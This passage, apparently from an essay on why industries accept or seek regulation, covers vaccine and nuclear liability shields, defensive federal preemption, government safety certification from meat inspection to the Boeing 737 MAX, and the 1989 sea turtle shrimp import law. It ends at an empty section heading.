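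In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the Supreme Court ruled 6–2 that the act bars all suits over a vaccine's design. Justice Sotomayor objected that this left nobody with a legal duty to make manufacturers improve their vaccines as science advanced. The history of the pertussis vaccine seems to support her. Japan switched in 1981 to a version without whole bacteria, which caused fewer reactions, but American babies did not get one until the 1990s. However, the newer vaccine's protection wears off sooner, and a jury looking at one injured child is poorly placed to weigh that against a lower risk of fever.

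The case also shows that the manufacturers' protection is more secure than injured people's access to compensation. Officials can narrow the injury table by regulation, which makes compensation harder to get, while the manufacturers' protection remains in the statute.

Officials can also add injuries to the table, which would increase payments from the fund without exposing manufacturers to lawsuits. In July 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, called the compensation program broken and promised to fix it. A bill introduced that month by Congressman Paul Gosar would instead remove manufacturers' protection from lawsuits. In January 2026 the government cut the number of diseases it recommended vaccinating all children against from 17 to 11, a change that doctors' groups challenged in court. The cut raised doubts about whether the program would keep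 covering the vaccines no longer recommended for all children, although removing a vaccine from the table takes a separate procedure.

### What the public received

| | Nuclear power | Childhood vaccines |
|---|---|---|
| New duties for firms | payments into the pool; waiver of defenses; public safety reviews | levy on each dose; batch records; injury reports |
| What the public received | up to $16.3 billion per accident, without proof of fault if it is severe | compensation without proof of fault; legal fees |
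| What the public gave up | any guaranteed payment above the cap | direct access to the courts; suits over design; larger awards for pain and suffering |

People injured by vaccines probably get better terms than people injured in nuclear accidents, since they can collect compensation without a catastrophe and the fund has no limit per incident. But Congress has never raised the $250,000 limit, which would be more than $700,000 had it kept up with inflation since 1986. The nuclear cap rises with inflation, and Congress has increased the industry's contribution far beyond its original size.

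Protection from lawsuits can also come with much less in return. During the COVID pandemic, a 2005 law protected vaccine makers from nearly all suits except those over willful misconduct. Injured people had to apply to a separate compensation program. By mid-2024, it had received more than 13,000 COVID claims and found fewer than 100 eligible.

### Would the companies have accepted the rules anyway?

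In both industries, licensing came before protection from lawsuits. The government had licensed vaccine makers since 1902, and the reactor companies had welcomed the 1954 act. The companies threatened to leave the business if Congress refused to protect them, but they did not threaten to resist safety rules. We therefore need to test whether they would have left.

The vaccine makers' threat was credible because two of the three had already carried it out. Vaccines were also a small part of most drug companies' sales, so leaving the market was easy. The threat had a precedent in 1976, when the government wanted to vaccinate the whole population against swine flu and insurers refused to cover the manufacturers. The companies would not release the vaccine until Congress made the government the defendant in any lawsuit.

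The evidence on nuclear power is more mixed. In *Duke Power*, the trial court found a "substantial likelihood" that the utility could not have finished its plants without the Price-Anderson Act. But between August 1987 and August 1988, the Department of Energy could not give its contractors new cover under the act. Contractors had told Congress they would refuse to work without that kind of protection. Yet the University of California renewed its contracts to run three national laboratories, and the operators of Brookhaven National Laboratory and the Nevada nuclear test site renewed theirs. They relied on a weaker indemnity under a defense law. General Electric, which had many other businesses to lose, refused a contract on those terms.

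As Brown notes, several countries, including Japan, set no limit on what a nuclear operator can owe after an accident. Japanese utilities built dozens of reactors under that rule, so an industry can exist without a limit. But Japanese law also provided for government help if damages from an accident exceeded an operator's insurance, and after Fukushima the government had to help keep compensation payments going.

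## Why do industries ask for a national rule once states start to act?

A company with a liability shield still has to obey state laws about its products. To escape those laws, an industry needs a national law that overrides them (preemption). Some industries that had fought national rules for years began asking for them soon after a few states acted.

A national rule can be a floor, which lets states set stricter standards, or a ceiling, which does not. ChangeLab Solutions, a public health law group, gives the Clean Water Act as an example of a floor, since states may set stricter pollution standards than the national one but not weaker ones. Campaigners usually want floors, while companies usually want ceilings, and this disagreement has since come up over AI bills.

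### How state laws change an industry's position

Usually one state, often California, sets a standard first, and other states prepare to copy it with variations. A firm that sells nationally then has to make several versions of its product and keep track of where it can sell each one. At some point, complying with a single national rule costs the firm less than complying with the different state rules.

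Suppose a company sells a million refrigerators a year, a tenth of them in each state that sets its own standard. A state standard adds $10 to the cost of each refrigerator sold there. The standards differ slightly, so the company also spends $2 million a year per state on making a separate version. A mild national standard would add only $2 per refrigerator. The table shows what the company would pay each year.

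| States with their own standard | No national rule | Mild floor | Mild ceiling | Strict standard nationwide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $2 million | $2 million | $10 million |
| 1 | $3 million | $4.8 million | $2 million | $10 million |
| 3 | $9 million | $10.4 million | $2 million | $10 million |
| 5 | $15 million | $16 million | $2 million | $10 million |

While no state has acted, the company opposes every national rule. Once one state acts, the company's cheapest option is a mild ceiling, a national rule that states can't exceed. The company never gains from a floor, which adds a national cost without removing the state ones. Once five states have acted, it would save $5 million a year even if Congress set the ceiling at the strict standard. A likely enough threat of state action has the same effect, as in any tactical acceptance.

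Bruce Ackerman, who co-wrote the book on the scrubber rule, described this pattern in a 1985 article with E. Donald Elliott and John Millian. The car and soft coal industries faced inconsistent and increasingly strict state laws. Ackerman, Elliott and Millian attributed the first important national air pollution laws partly to these industries' wish for uniform standards that would override the states, and not simply to a well-meaning Congress.

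DeShazo and Freeman (2007), in *Timing and form of federal regulation*, call this "defensive preemption". They add that environmentalists also have reasons to go to Congress, because state laws leave much of the country uncovered and states that regulate may lose factories to states that don't, which is the problem the match tax solved. When industry and environmentalists both want a national law, Congress is more likely to pass one. DeShazo and Freeman thought this was happening with climate change, and that a national law with tradable emissions permits was likely soon. The House passed such a bill in 2009, but the Senate never voted on it.

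Demand for a national rule can also come from the states themselves. Johnston (2014), in *A Positive Political Economic Theory of Environmental Federalization*, argues that older industrial states were already moving to regulate pollution and gained a competitive advantage when Congress imposed minimum standards on less developed states. This explains federal minimum standards better than it explains federal limits on how strict state rules can be.

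### Car exhaust

California required exhaust controls on new cars from the 1966 model year. Carmakers had argued that the rest of the country didn't need them, but came to accept national standards in 1965, when other states were considering their own. Congress told the health department to set limits that took account of feasibility and cost. The department's first national standard applied California's 1966 limits to 1968 models, two years after California.

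The 1965 law did not stop states from going further. In 1967 the carmakers asked Congress to bar states from setting stricter standards, arguing that mass production required a single standard, and Congress did so for 49 states. California's members of Congress argued that their state had unusually bad smog and had regulated first. Congress let California keep setting stricter standards if it obtained a federal waiver. A House committee had tried to weaken this exemption, but the full House restored it.

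In 1970 Congress tightened the national standard beyond what the industry had accepted, ordering cuts of about 90 percent in the main pollutants from cars over the carmakers' objections. Since 1977 other states have been allowed to adopt California's standards if they copy them exactly, so carmakers face at most two sets of rules. California still needs federal permission for its standards, however. In June 2025 Congress and President Trump revoked its waivers for rules on electric cars and on trucks, and California sued.

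The 1967 law also covered smokestacks, which mattered to the coal industry. For these, it let states choose their own air quality standards and gave the national government little power to enforce them. According to *Rinnai America Corp. v. SCAQMD* (2026), a smog ruling by the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, this approach proved ineffective and Congress replaced it in 1970 with a far stronger law.

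### Refrigerators and other appliances

Appliance makers made this bargain twice. In the mid-1970s California and other states began to set mandatory limits on how much energy appliances could use, and President Carter proposed national limits. The makers objected, but generally acquiesced once Congress agreed that the national standards would override state ones. The resulting 1978 law also required the Department of Energy to consider the effect of any standard on manufacturers. According to Nadel and Goldstein (1996), in *Appliance and Equipment Efficiency Standards*, many in the industry believed this would prevent the department from issuing standards at all. (Nadel and Goldstein worked for groups that lobbied for standards, so they knew the disputes well but were not neutral.)

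The Reagan administration then declined to set any standards and readily gave states permission to set their own. In December 1984 California adopted strict limits for refrigerators and central air conditioners, which the refrigerator makers vigorously opposed. By 1986 Arizona, Florida, Kansas, Massachusetts and New York had standards for at least one product. A court had also ruled that the department's refusal to set standards was illegal. The makers then offered to negotiate with NRDC, which had petitioned for California's limits and brought the lawsuit.

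They reached an agreement by the middle of 1986. The makers got a strong ceiling: a state that wanted its own standard would have to prove an unusual and compelling local need, and the department would have to find that the standard did not significantly burden national manufacturing or sales. In return, they accepted limits written into the law itself and a schedule for considering stricter ones. For a refrigerator with automatic defrost and the freezer on top, the limit from 1990 was:

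maximum kilowatt-hours per year = 23.5 × adjusted volume + 471

Adjusted volume is the capacity in cubic feet, with freezer space counting for more. At an adjusted volume of 20 cubic feet, the limit is 941 kilowatt-hours a year. The average new refrigerator in 1972 used 1,726.

President Reagan vetoed the bill in November 1986, after Congress had adjourned and could no longer override him. In his veto message (Reagan Library, 1986), he objected that the bill intruded on the free market and on the states, and that it would add $1.4 billion a year to what consumers paid for appliances. The bill's supporters tried again in 1987. Reagan's *Statement of Administration Policy* (1987) called the new Senate bill "virtually identical" and threatened another veto, but three weeks later the administration said it had no objection to the House version. Reagan signed the law that March, possibly because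 Congress was in session and could vote to override a veto.

Environmentalists had obtained an unusual safeguard in the U.S. Congress' *National Appliance Energy Conservation Act of 1987* (1987). If the department did not publish a decision on updating the refrigerator limits before 1990, the limits that California had adopted in 1984 for later models would take effect in the state in 1993, despite the national law. The department issued stricter limits in 1989, and the industry did not challenge them. By 1994 the average new refrigerator used 653 kilowatt-hours a year. Rebates and rising electricity prices helped reduce energy use, but the largest improvements generally came around when new standards took effect.

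Many other updates came late. GAO, Congress's auditing office, found in 2007 that the department had missed all 34 deadlines that had passed, some by as much as 15 years. The Washington Times (2007) reported GAO's estimate that consumers would have saved $28 billion if the department had met its deadlines for the four product groups that use the most energy. After opponents of regulation gained influence in Congress in 1994, manufacturers tried to disable the program and won a one-year moratorium on new standards. Several frustrated states considered acting themselves, but the ceiling still applied to the products it covered.

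### Chemicals

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which DuPont helped to write, let existing chemicals stay on the market without safety tests. At a hearing in August 2006 (*Senate Hearing 109-1078*), the American Chemistry Council, the industry's main trade association, told senators that the law "works well." It opposed a bill that would have required manufacturers to certify that their products were safe. Another witness mentioned that California legislators had introduced 35 bills on chemicals the year before.

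In the summer of 2009, the council published ten principles for a new national law. In *It's Time to Modernize TSCA* (Dooley, 2011), the council's president asked for a system under which "states and cities are no longer motivated to act on their own." By then, legislators in more than 30 states had introduced chemical safety bills or planned to, according to testimony before the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee.

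The council was selective about which national law it would support. In 2010 it strongly opposed a stricter House bill. Denison (2010), in *Not playing nice*, treated this as evidence that the industry was not serious about reform. In 2013 the council urged Congress to pass a bill with much broader preemption. The Center for Progressive Reform, which favors stronger regulation, warned that this bill would essentially eliminate state regulation and private lawsuits over chemicals.

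Preemption became narrower as the negotiations went on. *Understanding Preemption in the Lautenberg Act* (Denison, 2015) explains that under a later Senate bill, an EPA decision would block state restrictions only for the uses and dangers the agency had considered. But states would lose the power to impose new restrictions on a high-priority chemical as soon as the EPA began to assess it, which could be seven years before any national rule. Opponents called this gap a "regulatory void."

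The law Congress passed in June 2016 shortened the gap between blocking state action and imposing a national rule. States generally cannot add restrictions while the EPA evaluates a chemical, which should take about three years. If the agency finds an unreasonable risk, states can act again until the national rule takes effect. The law also preserved restrictions that states had imposed before April 22, 2016, so it replaced few existing state rules and mainly limited future ones.

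For most chemicals, there was no state rule to weaken. Denison, who worked for the Environmental Defense Fund and accepted some preemption to win Republican votes, noted in 2015 that about 200 state actions had restricted only about a dozen chemicals or groups of chemicals. No state had banned asbestos, except in brake pads. In 2024, the EPA used the new law to ban the last type of asbestos still in use. The industry now wants further changes, and the American Chemistry Council's *ACC Welcomes Senate EPW Review of TSCA Discussion Draft* (2026) backs draft amendments meant to speed up the EPA's review of new chemicals.

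### Do they want uniformity or weaker rules?

A national ceiling can give companies uniform rules, weaker rules or both, and they usually mention only uniformity. A firm that wants only uniformity will accept the strictest state's standard nationwide, which gives one way to tell the motives apart. The makers of ballasts, which control the current in fluorescent lamps, agreed in 1988 to national standards that matched the state standards they replaced. Carmakers accepted California's existing limits nationwide in 1965, with a delay, but two years later they tried to stop California from tightening its limits.

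A firm that fails the test may still have an interest in uniformity. In the refrigerator example, a company facing one state's standard would have to spend $10 million complying with a strict national rule to avoid $3 million in state costs. Its complaint about separate versions is true, but the strict rule would cost it more. The strictest state may also have unusual problems. Pollution controls that were worthwhile in smoggy Los Angeles might have been wasteful in Montana.

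Passing the test isn't conclusive either, because a firm may accept the strictest current standard to avoid a stricter one later. It also matters whether the firm accepts a schedule for updates, and whether it accepts that states can act if the national regulator does not. The refrigerator makers accepted both in 1987, but they had earlier opposed almost any standard, which suggests that they agreed because they were losing in the states and in court.

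The 2013 chemicals bill is better evidence that companies wanted weaker rules. Under its original text, the EPA could have blocked state restrictions on a chemical by classifying it as low priority, without imposing any restrictions of its own. A company that only wanted one rule instead of fifty would not need this provision.

### The case for a single national rule

Companies can be right about the costs of differing state rules even if they also want weaker rules. Dooley pointed out that a chemical may change hands and cross state lines many times before it is in a finished product. Companies that make separate versions of a product for different states spend money that could have gone into making all of them safer. Small states may also lack the staff to assess chemicals, so their residents depend on a national program for protection.

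However, there are often far fewer than fifty different standards. In the early 1980s, several states considered copying California's appliance standards but found that doing so would save little energy, because California's standards had already improved the appliances sold in their markets. Companies have also reformulated products nationally in response to restrictions in a few states. In such cases, their real objection may be to one strict state's rules.

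Pollution that drifts across state borders is a good reason for a national minimum standard, since the people downwind cannot vote in the state that produces it. But it does not justify a limit on how strict states can be, because a state that cuts its own pollution does its neighbors no harm. The argument for a limit is stronger when companies sell the same product everywhere and one state's rule raises the price for buyers in other states.

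Even a carefully negotiated ceiling can lead to disputes about which state and local rules it blocks. In 2024 the air quality agency for the Los Angeles area adopted a rule that phases out certain gas water heaters and boilers because they emit nitrogen oxides, which help form smog. Two water heater manufacturers and several trade groups sued, arguing that the national law on appliance efficiency prohibited the rule. In July 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled against them 2–1. The majority held that Congress meant to end a patchwork of efficiency standards, not to stop states from using emissions limits to meet national air quality standards.

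## Why do firms ask the government to certify that their products are safe?

A national law can also help a company sell its products. In *Playing the Defense*, Newman (2024) quotes a representative of Armour, one of the big Chicago meatpackers, who said in 1898 that the packers knew their meat was good but that federal inspection "acts as a guarantee by the government." Customers could not check meat for disease themselves and had little reason to trust Armour's own assurances.

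### Why careful firms lose sales

In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof explained what happens when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. In his example, used cars are worth anything from $0 to $2,000 to their owners (in round figures), and each is worth 50% more to a buyer. At a price of $1,000, only owners whose cars are worth less than that to them will sell. The average car on offer is then worth $500 to its owner and $750 to a buyer, so nobody pays $1,000. The same thing happens at every other price, so no cars are sold, even though each is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

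Buyers often can't tell whether a product is safe. Suppose shoppers would pay $1.00 for a tin of meat they knew was safe and 40 cents for one they knew was risky. A safe tin costs 75 cents to make and a risky one costs 35 cents. If shoppers believe that half of all tins are safe but can't tell which, they will pay 70 cents for any tin. The careful packer then loses 5 cents on each tin, while the careless packer earns 35. A trusted inspection costing 10 cents a tin would let the careful packer charge $1.00 and earn 15 cents.

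Firms in such a market also share a reputation. If shoppers believed that 80 percent of tins were safe, they would pay 88 cents, and a careful packer would earn 13 cents a tin. If a scandal at another company then lowered their estimate to 50 percent, the careful packer would lose money on each tin. No single firm profits from improving the industry's reputation on its own. If one of ten equal packers switches from careless to careful, it spends 40 cents more per tin but raises the price of every packer's tins by only 6 cents.

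Akerlof lists private remedies, such as guarantees and brand names, which let a disappointed customer get a refund or shop elsewhere. These remedies work less well for safety. Someone who falls ill weeks after eating pork may not know which ham was responsible, and a refund can't help someone the product has killed. The meatpackers had brands, and by about 1900 the Chicago stockyards had half a million visitors a year, but visitors couldn't tell from a tour what was in a sealed can.

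A private body can test products, but if firms choose and pay their tester, a strict one may lose clients to a lenient one. The independent evaluators that test AI models have a similar problem. Private testing is more believable when the people who would pay for an accident support it. Fire insurers, for example, backed Underwriters' Laboratories, which has tested electrical goods since the 1890s.

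### Pork that Europe would not buy

Between 1879 and 1881, Germany and several other European countries banned American pork. Their farmers wanted protection from cheap imports, and a health ban was easier to defend than a tariff that raised food prices. But some American pork did carry the worms that cause trichinosis, a disease people get from eating undercooked meat. American meat exports fell from $134 million in 1881 to $69 million in 1882.

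According to Newman, the Chicago packers hesitated to ask for federal inspection because it would look like an admission that their meat was unsafe. By 1884, however, their lobbyist was asking for voluntary inspection of exports at the packers' own expense. The packers wanted officials to vouch for their meat, but that same year they fought the creation of the Bureau of Animal Industry, which would quarantine diseased livestock.

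American Heritage's *Beef Pork and History* quotes a livestock paper's prediction that inspection would open foreign ports within a month. When Congress took up a bill in 1890, the packers had it changed for their own convenience, so that inspectors would work in Chicago instead of at the ports and would examine salted meat only for countries that insisted. The law passed in August, but Germany and other countries kept their bans because it did not cover carcasses.

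The Meat Inspection Act of March 1891 was stricter. It required inspectors to examine animals before and after slaughter if the meat was for export, and it allowed packers to have meat for other American states inspected too. Taxpayers covered the cost. Philip Armour said the packers had no objection. Exports had fallen to $59 million in 1889 but recovered to $114 million by 1900, although Germany continued to protect its farmers.

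The packers also had a problem at home, where local butchers were telling the public that Chicago beef was diseased. In *The Rise of the Chicago Packers and the Origins of Meat Inspection*, Libecap (1992) traces both the 1891 law and the Sherman Act of 1890, the country's first national antitrust law, partly to two groups: local slaughterhouses, which were losing business to cheap refrigerated beef from Chicago, and farmers who sold their cattle to the packers. He found no evidence of a major health problem with beef at the time. FEE, a free-market advocacy group, quotes this conclusion to argue that the law was unnecessary. If Libecap is right, the packers had a good reason to want a government stamp on beef sold at home, because they could use it to rebut their competitors' accusations.

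Meatpackers liked having the government's stamp on their meat more than they liked being inspected. A packer took the loss when inspectors condemned a carcass, and Newman reports that the big packers secretly sold condemned meat to Americans. Congress introduced penalties for this in 1895.

### Who would pay, and what the label would say

In February 1906, Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* described filthy conditions in Chicago's meatpacking plants, and meat sales fell. President Theodore Roosevelt sent two investigators, Reynolds and Neill, who reported seeing workers shovel meat from dirty wooden floors (*Conditions in Chicago Stock Yards*, 1906). In one plant they found scraps, including pigskin and bits of rope, about to be made into potted ham. Officials at the Bureau of Animal Industry accused Sinclair of misrepresenting the facts, but Reynolds and Neill stated as fact only what they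 had verified themselves.

They also objected to the labels. Government inspectors saw the animal when it was killed but knew nothing about what later went into the can. Yet the cans carried a statement that inspectors had passed the contents under the 1891 act, with the words "Quality guaranteed" directly below. In his message to Congress, Roosevelt threatened to forbid inspection labels on canned meat unless Congress extended inspection to every stage of preparation. The threat was serious because companies had come to rely on the label.

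The Senate had already passed a strict bill by Albert Beveridge of Indiana. The House agriculture committee, whose chairman was friendly to the packers, then wrote its own version with help from their representatives. The two bills differed on three points that mattered a great deal to the packers.

| | Senate bill | House committee's first version | Final act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of inspection | packers pay | taxpayers pay | taxpayers pay |
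| Date on canned meat | required | not required | not required |
| Agriculture secretary's decisions | final | packers can appeal to the courts | no special right of appeal |

Thomas Wilson, who spoke for the packers, told the committee that the government could send as many inspectors as it liked, "provided we do not have to pay for them." Roosevelt wanted a fee on each animal, which he said would never exceed 8 cents, because he feared that Congress would quietly stop funding the inspectors once the public lost interest. Congress responded with a permanent annual appropriation. The fee would have been small compared with the damage from the scandal. The Oregonian's *Who Shall Pay the Cost?* (1906) quoted a spokesman for the stock raisers, who said that the price they received for beef had dropped by more than 70 cents per hundred pounds in a few weeks. On a 1,000-pound animal, that is over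 $7, or nearly 90 times the maximum fee. The raisers wanted the government to pay, but he said they would "pay any cost" if they had to.

The Morning Oregonian's *Meat Inspection Bill Is Passed* (1906) records an objection from John Sharp Williams, the Democratic leader in the House. Williams accepted that the public should normally pay for sanitary laws, since nobody is to blame for a plague. But he thought the packers should pay to fix this problem because they had caused it.

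Reynolds and Neill had found moldy canned meat that was several years old, and a date on each can would have helped shoppers avoid old meat. Roosevelt didn't insist on the date, and the Senate gave way on both the date and the cost. The Manawatu Herald's *Meat Inspection Bill* (1906), a cable printed in New Zealand, described the packers as "jubilant."

The packers did not win everything. Roosevelt complained to the committee's chairman that the clause on appeals showed "a deliberate purpose to interfere with effective administration," according to the archive's summary of *Letter from Theodore Roosevelt to James Wolcott Wadsworth* (1906), and the committee removed it. In a quotation collected by the Cry Wolf Project, Wilson questioned whether the agriculture secretary should decide what counted as sanitary, but the final act gave the secretary's department that power. In another letter,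 printed in The Leavenworth Times, Roosevelt warned that the weaker House version would hurt "the honest packer." This is close to Akerlof's argument, since a careful firm gains little from a stamp that careless firms can also get.

Newman, a fellow of the libertarian Mises Institute, regards both acts as cronyism, though he thinks the packers were defending themselves against a worse bill in 1906 and didn't start the campaign for that year's law. The law helped them against small competitors because no firm could now sell meat across state lines without an inspector, and the department could decline to send one to a plant it considered too small. Newman reports that the number of interstate packers fell from 923 in 1906 to 300 in 1910, which is hard to reconcile with his statement that the department was inspecting more plants. The Chicago packers' share of inspected slaughter rose from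 60 percent in 1908 to 69 percent in 1919, partly because of wartime orders from Europe.

Even Newman accepts that federal regulation improved the quality of meat, but exports still fell from $115 million in 1906 to $68 million in 1914. He blames *The Jungle* for the fall, though a growing American population probably also left less meat to export.

### Antitoxin from a horse with tetanus

In 1901, thirteen children in St. Louis died of tetanus after receiving diphtheria antitoxin, a medicine made from horse blood. Their doses came from a horse called Jim, which had caught tetanus. Two officials had released some of its serum instead of destroying it all. Soon afterwards, contaminated smallpox vaccine killed nine children in New Jersey.

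Parents couldn't see whether a vial of diphtheria antitoxin contained tetanus, so commercial manufacturers stood to lose customers even though the city of St. Louis had made the contaminated antitoxin itself. A popular account on the website Brewminate says that parents across the country refused antitoxin and that Chicago's death rate from diphtheria rose by a third. If this is accurate, many more children may have died because their parents refused the antitoxin than died from the contamination.

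The Biologics Control Act, which Congress passed in July 1902, required companies that sold serums and vaccines across state lines to get a federal license and put expiration dates on their products. Four years later, the meatpackers would not accept expiration dates on canned beef.

This law is a weaker example of industry demand than the meat acts, because we lack evidence that manufacturers lobbied for it. *Biologics Centennial* (Junod 2002), a short history by the official historian of the Food and Drug Administration, credits the medical society of the District of Columbia with proposing the law and doesn't mention any lobbying by companies. Other historians have reported that large producers such as Parke-Davis and H. K. Mulford welcomed it. They had reason to, since they already employed scientists and ran modern laboratories, and many small producers did not.

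### Aircraft makers ask for regulation

Aircraft makers clearly wanted federal regulation. Their trade association lobbied for it for years, and Herbert Hoover, then commerce secretary, remarked that no other industry wanted to be regulated by the government.

After the First World War, the army sold its surplus training planes, some for a few hundred dollars. Stunt pilots bought them and toured the country, selling rides and putting on wing-walking shows at county fairs. They needed no federal license, and nobody had to check that their planes were fit to fly. People read about their crashes in the newspapers and concluded that flying was dangerous. Companies that wanted to carry mail or passengers shared the stunt pilots' reputation, and they had trouble finding insurers and investors.

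Insurers tried a private solution first. In the early 1920s, Underwriters' Laboratories began to register aircraft and pilots, but registration was voluntary, so the people causing many of the accidents could ignore it. Private seals and voluntary public ones all have this limit. Customers can use a seal to identify careful firms, but it can't stop other firms from having the accidents that frighten customers away from the whole industry. To prevent those accidents, the industry needs a rule that everyone has to obey.

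Under the Air Commerce Act of May 1926, the Commerce Department would license pilots, certify that aircraft were airworthy, write traffic rules and investigate accidents. It would also light the air routes for night flying at public expense, which was a valuable subsidy. The industry had other commercial reasons to support the law. It preferred one national law to a collection of state ones, and the makers of new planes stood to benefit from inspections that old army surplus planes would struggle to pass.

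American airlines carried about 6,000 passengers in 1926 and 173,000 in 1929. They had 24 fatal crashes in 1926 and 1927 combined, and 51 in 1929 alone. Crashes per year therefore roughly quadrupled while passenger numbers grew almost thirtyfold. Insurers formed two large pools to cover aviation, in 1927 and 1929, which suggests that they had become more comfortable with the risk. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 doesn't explain all of this growth, because Charles Lindbergh's flight across the Atlantic in May 1927 also made Americans enthusiastic about flying. Deaths per passenger-mile fell steeply in the 1930s, probably as much because of better aircraft as because of inspection.

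The act also told the department to promote aviation, which affected what it disclosed about crashes. For several years it published accident statistics but kept its findings about individual crashes secret. Then, in March 1931, a crash in Kansas killed Knute Rockne, a nationally famous football coach, and public pressure forced the department to disclose what it was learning. It also temporarily grounded planes of the same type, whose wooden wings could rot inside where inspectors could not easily see.

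### When a seal is worth asking for

The theory also explains why some industries in earlier sections never asked for certification. Cotton dust harmed mill workers, but shoppers had no reason to fear the cloth. CFCs didn't make a refrigerator dangerous to its owner. Anyone can see that a table saw is dangerous, and carpenters kept buying saws without a brake. Reactor companies in the 1950s were more like the early airlines because their neighbors could not judge the danger, which may be why the industry supported public safety reviews in 1957.

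Certification helps an industry most when customers don't yet trust it or have just stopped trusting it. A firm with a strong reputation of its own gains less, and may even be worse off if the government also certifies its unknown competitors.

How strict a test firms want is a separate question. In the tin example, suppose half of all tins are safe and inspection costs 10 cents a tin. Inspectors pass every safe tin and some unsafe ones, and shoppers know how accurate the inspectors are.

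| Unsafe tins that pass | Price of a stamped tin | Careful packer's profit | Careless packer's profit on a tin that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | $1.00 | 15 cents | no tins pass |
| one in three | 85 cents | nothing | 40 cents |
| all | 70 cents | −15 cents | 25 cents |

The careful packer needs inspectors who catch at least two-thirds of unsafe tins, but shoppers rarely know how good inspectors are. If shoppers trust the stamp completely and every tin gets one, all tins sell for $1.00. The careful packer still earns 15 cents per tin, and the careless one earns 55. A trusted stamp backed by very little testing is therefore worth most to careless firms. The "Quality guaranteed" cans of 1906 came close to having such a stamp.

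### When the company does the government's testing

A regulator that certifies complicated products needs experts, and most of them work for the companies that make the products. So governments sometimes let a company do part of the certifying, as Congress did when it allowed Mattel to test its own toys. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which now certifies American aircraft, has for decades authorized manufacturers' employees to check designs on its behalf. Boeing has managed its own group of these employees since 2009.

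Boeing's 737 MAX had a system called MCAS that could automatically push the plane's nose down based on a reading from a single sensor. During development, Boeing made the system much more powerful. The FAA officials who decided what pilots had to learn did not know about this change and agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Faulty sensor readings triggered it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines and the victims' families, to settle a criminal charge that it had deceived the FAA.

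In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of respondents who did certification work on the FAA's behalf said they had felt undue pressure. These employees know the aircraft better than any official could, but Boeing pays them and decides on their promotions. Delegation doesn't always end badly. The FAA relied on manufacturers' employees throughout the period from March 2009 to the end of 2018, when accidents on U.S. airlines killed one passenger. But under delegation, the regulator may not learn about a problem that the company has reasons to play down.

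The arrangement was bad for Boeing too. Grounding the MAX cost the company around $20 billion, far more than a stricter review would have. American certification also lost value abroad. Other countries had usually accepted the FAA's judgment of American planes, but after the second crash China, the European Union and many others grounded the MAX before the United States did. European regulators then ran their own flight tests before letting it return to service in January 2021.

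## Why do firms regulated at home want the rules extended to foreign competitors?

An official certificate helps a manufacturer sell abroad, but many safety rules just make its products more expensive than foreign ones. American CFC producers learned this when the 1978 aerosol ban cost them sales and their European competitors kept selling. A firm in this position can try to get the rule repealed. If repeal looks unlikely, it can ask its government to make foreigners obey the same rule, through a treaty, an import restriction or a charge at the border. (The European Union's charge on the carbon emitted in making imported steel, cement and some other goods applies to imports from January 2026.)

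In *Baptists and Bootleggers for the Environment*, the political scientist Elizabeth DeSombre (1995) examined 13 American laws that restricted, or threatened to restrict, imports from countries with weaker conservation rules. She found that industry and environmentalists might fight over a rule at first, but once it was in force they formed a coalition to impose it on other countries. She argued that the laws were not simply protectionism.

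DeSombre's book *Domestic Sources of International Environmental Policy* (2000) turned this into a two-stage theory. In the first stage, the United States tries to extend a domestic rule abroad when both environmentalists and the regulated industry would gain. DeSombre looked at endangered species, air pollution and ocean fisheries, and found no case in which one group started such an attempt without the other. In the second stage, foreign governments tend to give in when the threat of sanctions is credible and losing American customers would cost them more than adopting the rule. Broad international approval of the rule made little difference.

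In a review of the book, Stevis objected that it treats the government as only responding to outside pressure. Officials may not want sanctions to succeed if success would endanger something they care about more, such as the trading system. Both the theory and this objection fit the shrimp fishers' case fairly well.

### The turtle law

Shrimp trawlers usually drag their nets for more than 90 minutes, which is longer than a sea turtle can hold its breath. In 1987 the National Marine Fisheries Service estimated that trawlers drowned 11,179 turtles a year off the southeastern United States. It had already developed a turtle excluder device, a grid that lets shrimp into the end of the net and sends turtles out through a hatch. The agency built these devices and delivered them to any shrimper who agreed to use one, but less than 1 percent of the fleet was using them by 1985, according to Louisiana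 Sea Grant. In 1987 the agency made them mandatory in waters with turtles.

The shrimpers resisted fiercely. A device could cost as little as $200, but they feared it would let shrimp escape too. Louisiana challenged the rule in court and lost. *US-import prohibition of certain shrimp and shrimp products (1998)* (Musto and Redgwell, 2017) quotes a description of the shrimpers' protest as the first successful blockade of American harbors since the War of 1812. The government wavered, but environmental groups sued and got the rule reinstated in October 1989.

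Congress passed the import law, known as Section 609, the following month. It banned imports of shrimp caught with equipment that could harm sea turtles, starting no later than May 1991. A country was exempt if the president certified that it protected turtles about as well as the United States did or that its fishing posed no threat to them. The senators who spoke for the law included John Breaux and Bennett Johnston of Louisiana, who had long opposed the devices. Richard Shelby of Alabama argued for an early version by saying there was "little evidence" that the devices would help turtles survive. Johnston pointed out that American shrimpers would gain even if foreign governments refused to cooperate, because reduced imports would raise prices.

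In *Turtle Island Restoration Network v. Evans*, Clevenger (2002) wrote for a federal appeals court and concluded from these speeches that the law's primary purpose was to protect American shrimpers, not turtles. Judge Pauline Newman dissented, quoting other passages where the senators said they wanted to protect turtles worldwide. The speeches support both readings, as DeSombre's theory predicts. However, the speeches are better evidence of what Gulf senators thought shrimpers wanted than of what shrimpers asked for in 1989.

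The evidence on the shrimpers is clearer for later years. The State Department at first applied the law only to countries around the Caribbean and the western Atlantic. Kibel's *Justice For the Sea Turtle* attributes this to the Bush and Clinton administrations' wish to avoid a trade dispute, which is the kind of official reluctance Stevis had in mind. The environmental group Earth Island Institute sued, and a trade court ordered the government to apply the ban worldwide from May 1996. The president of the Georgia Fisherman's Association welcomed the decision, saying it was "way past time" for shrimpers in all countries to use the devices.

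### What the trade judges decided

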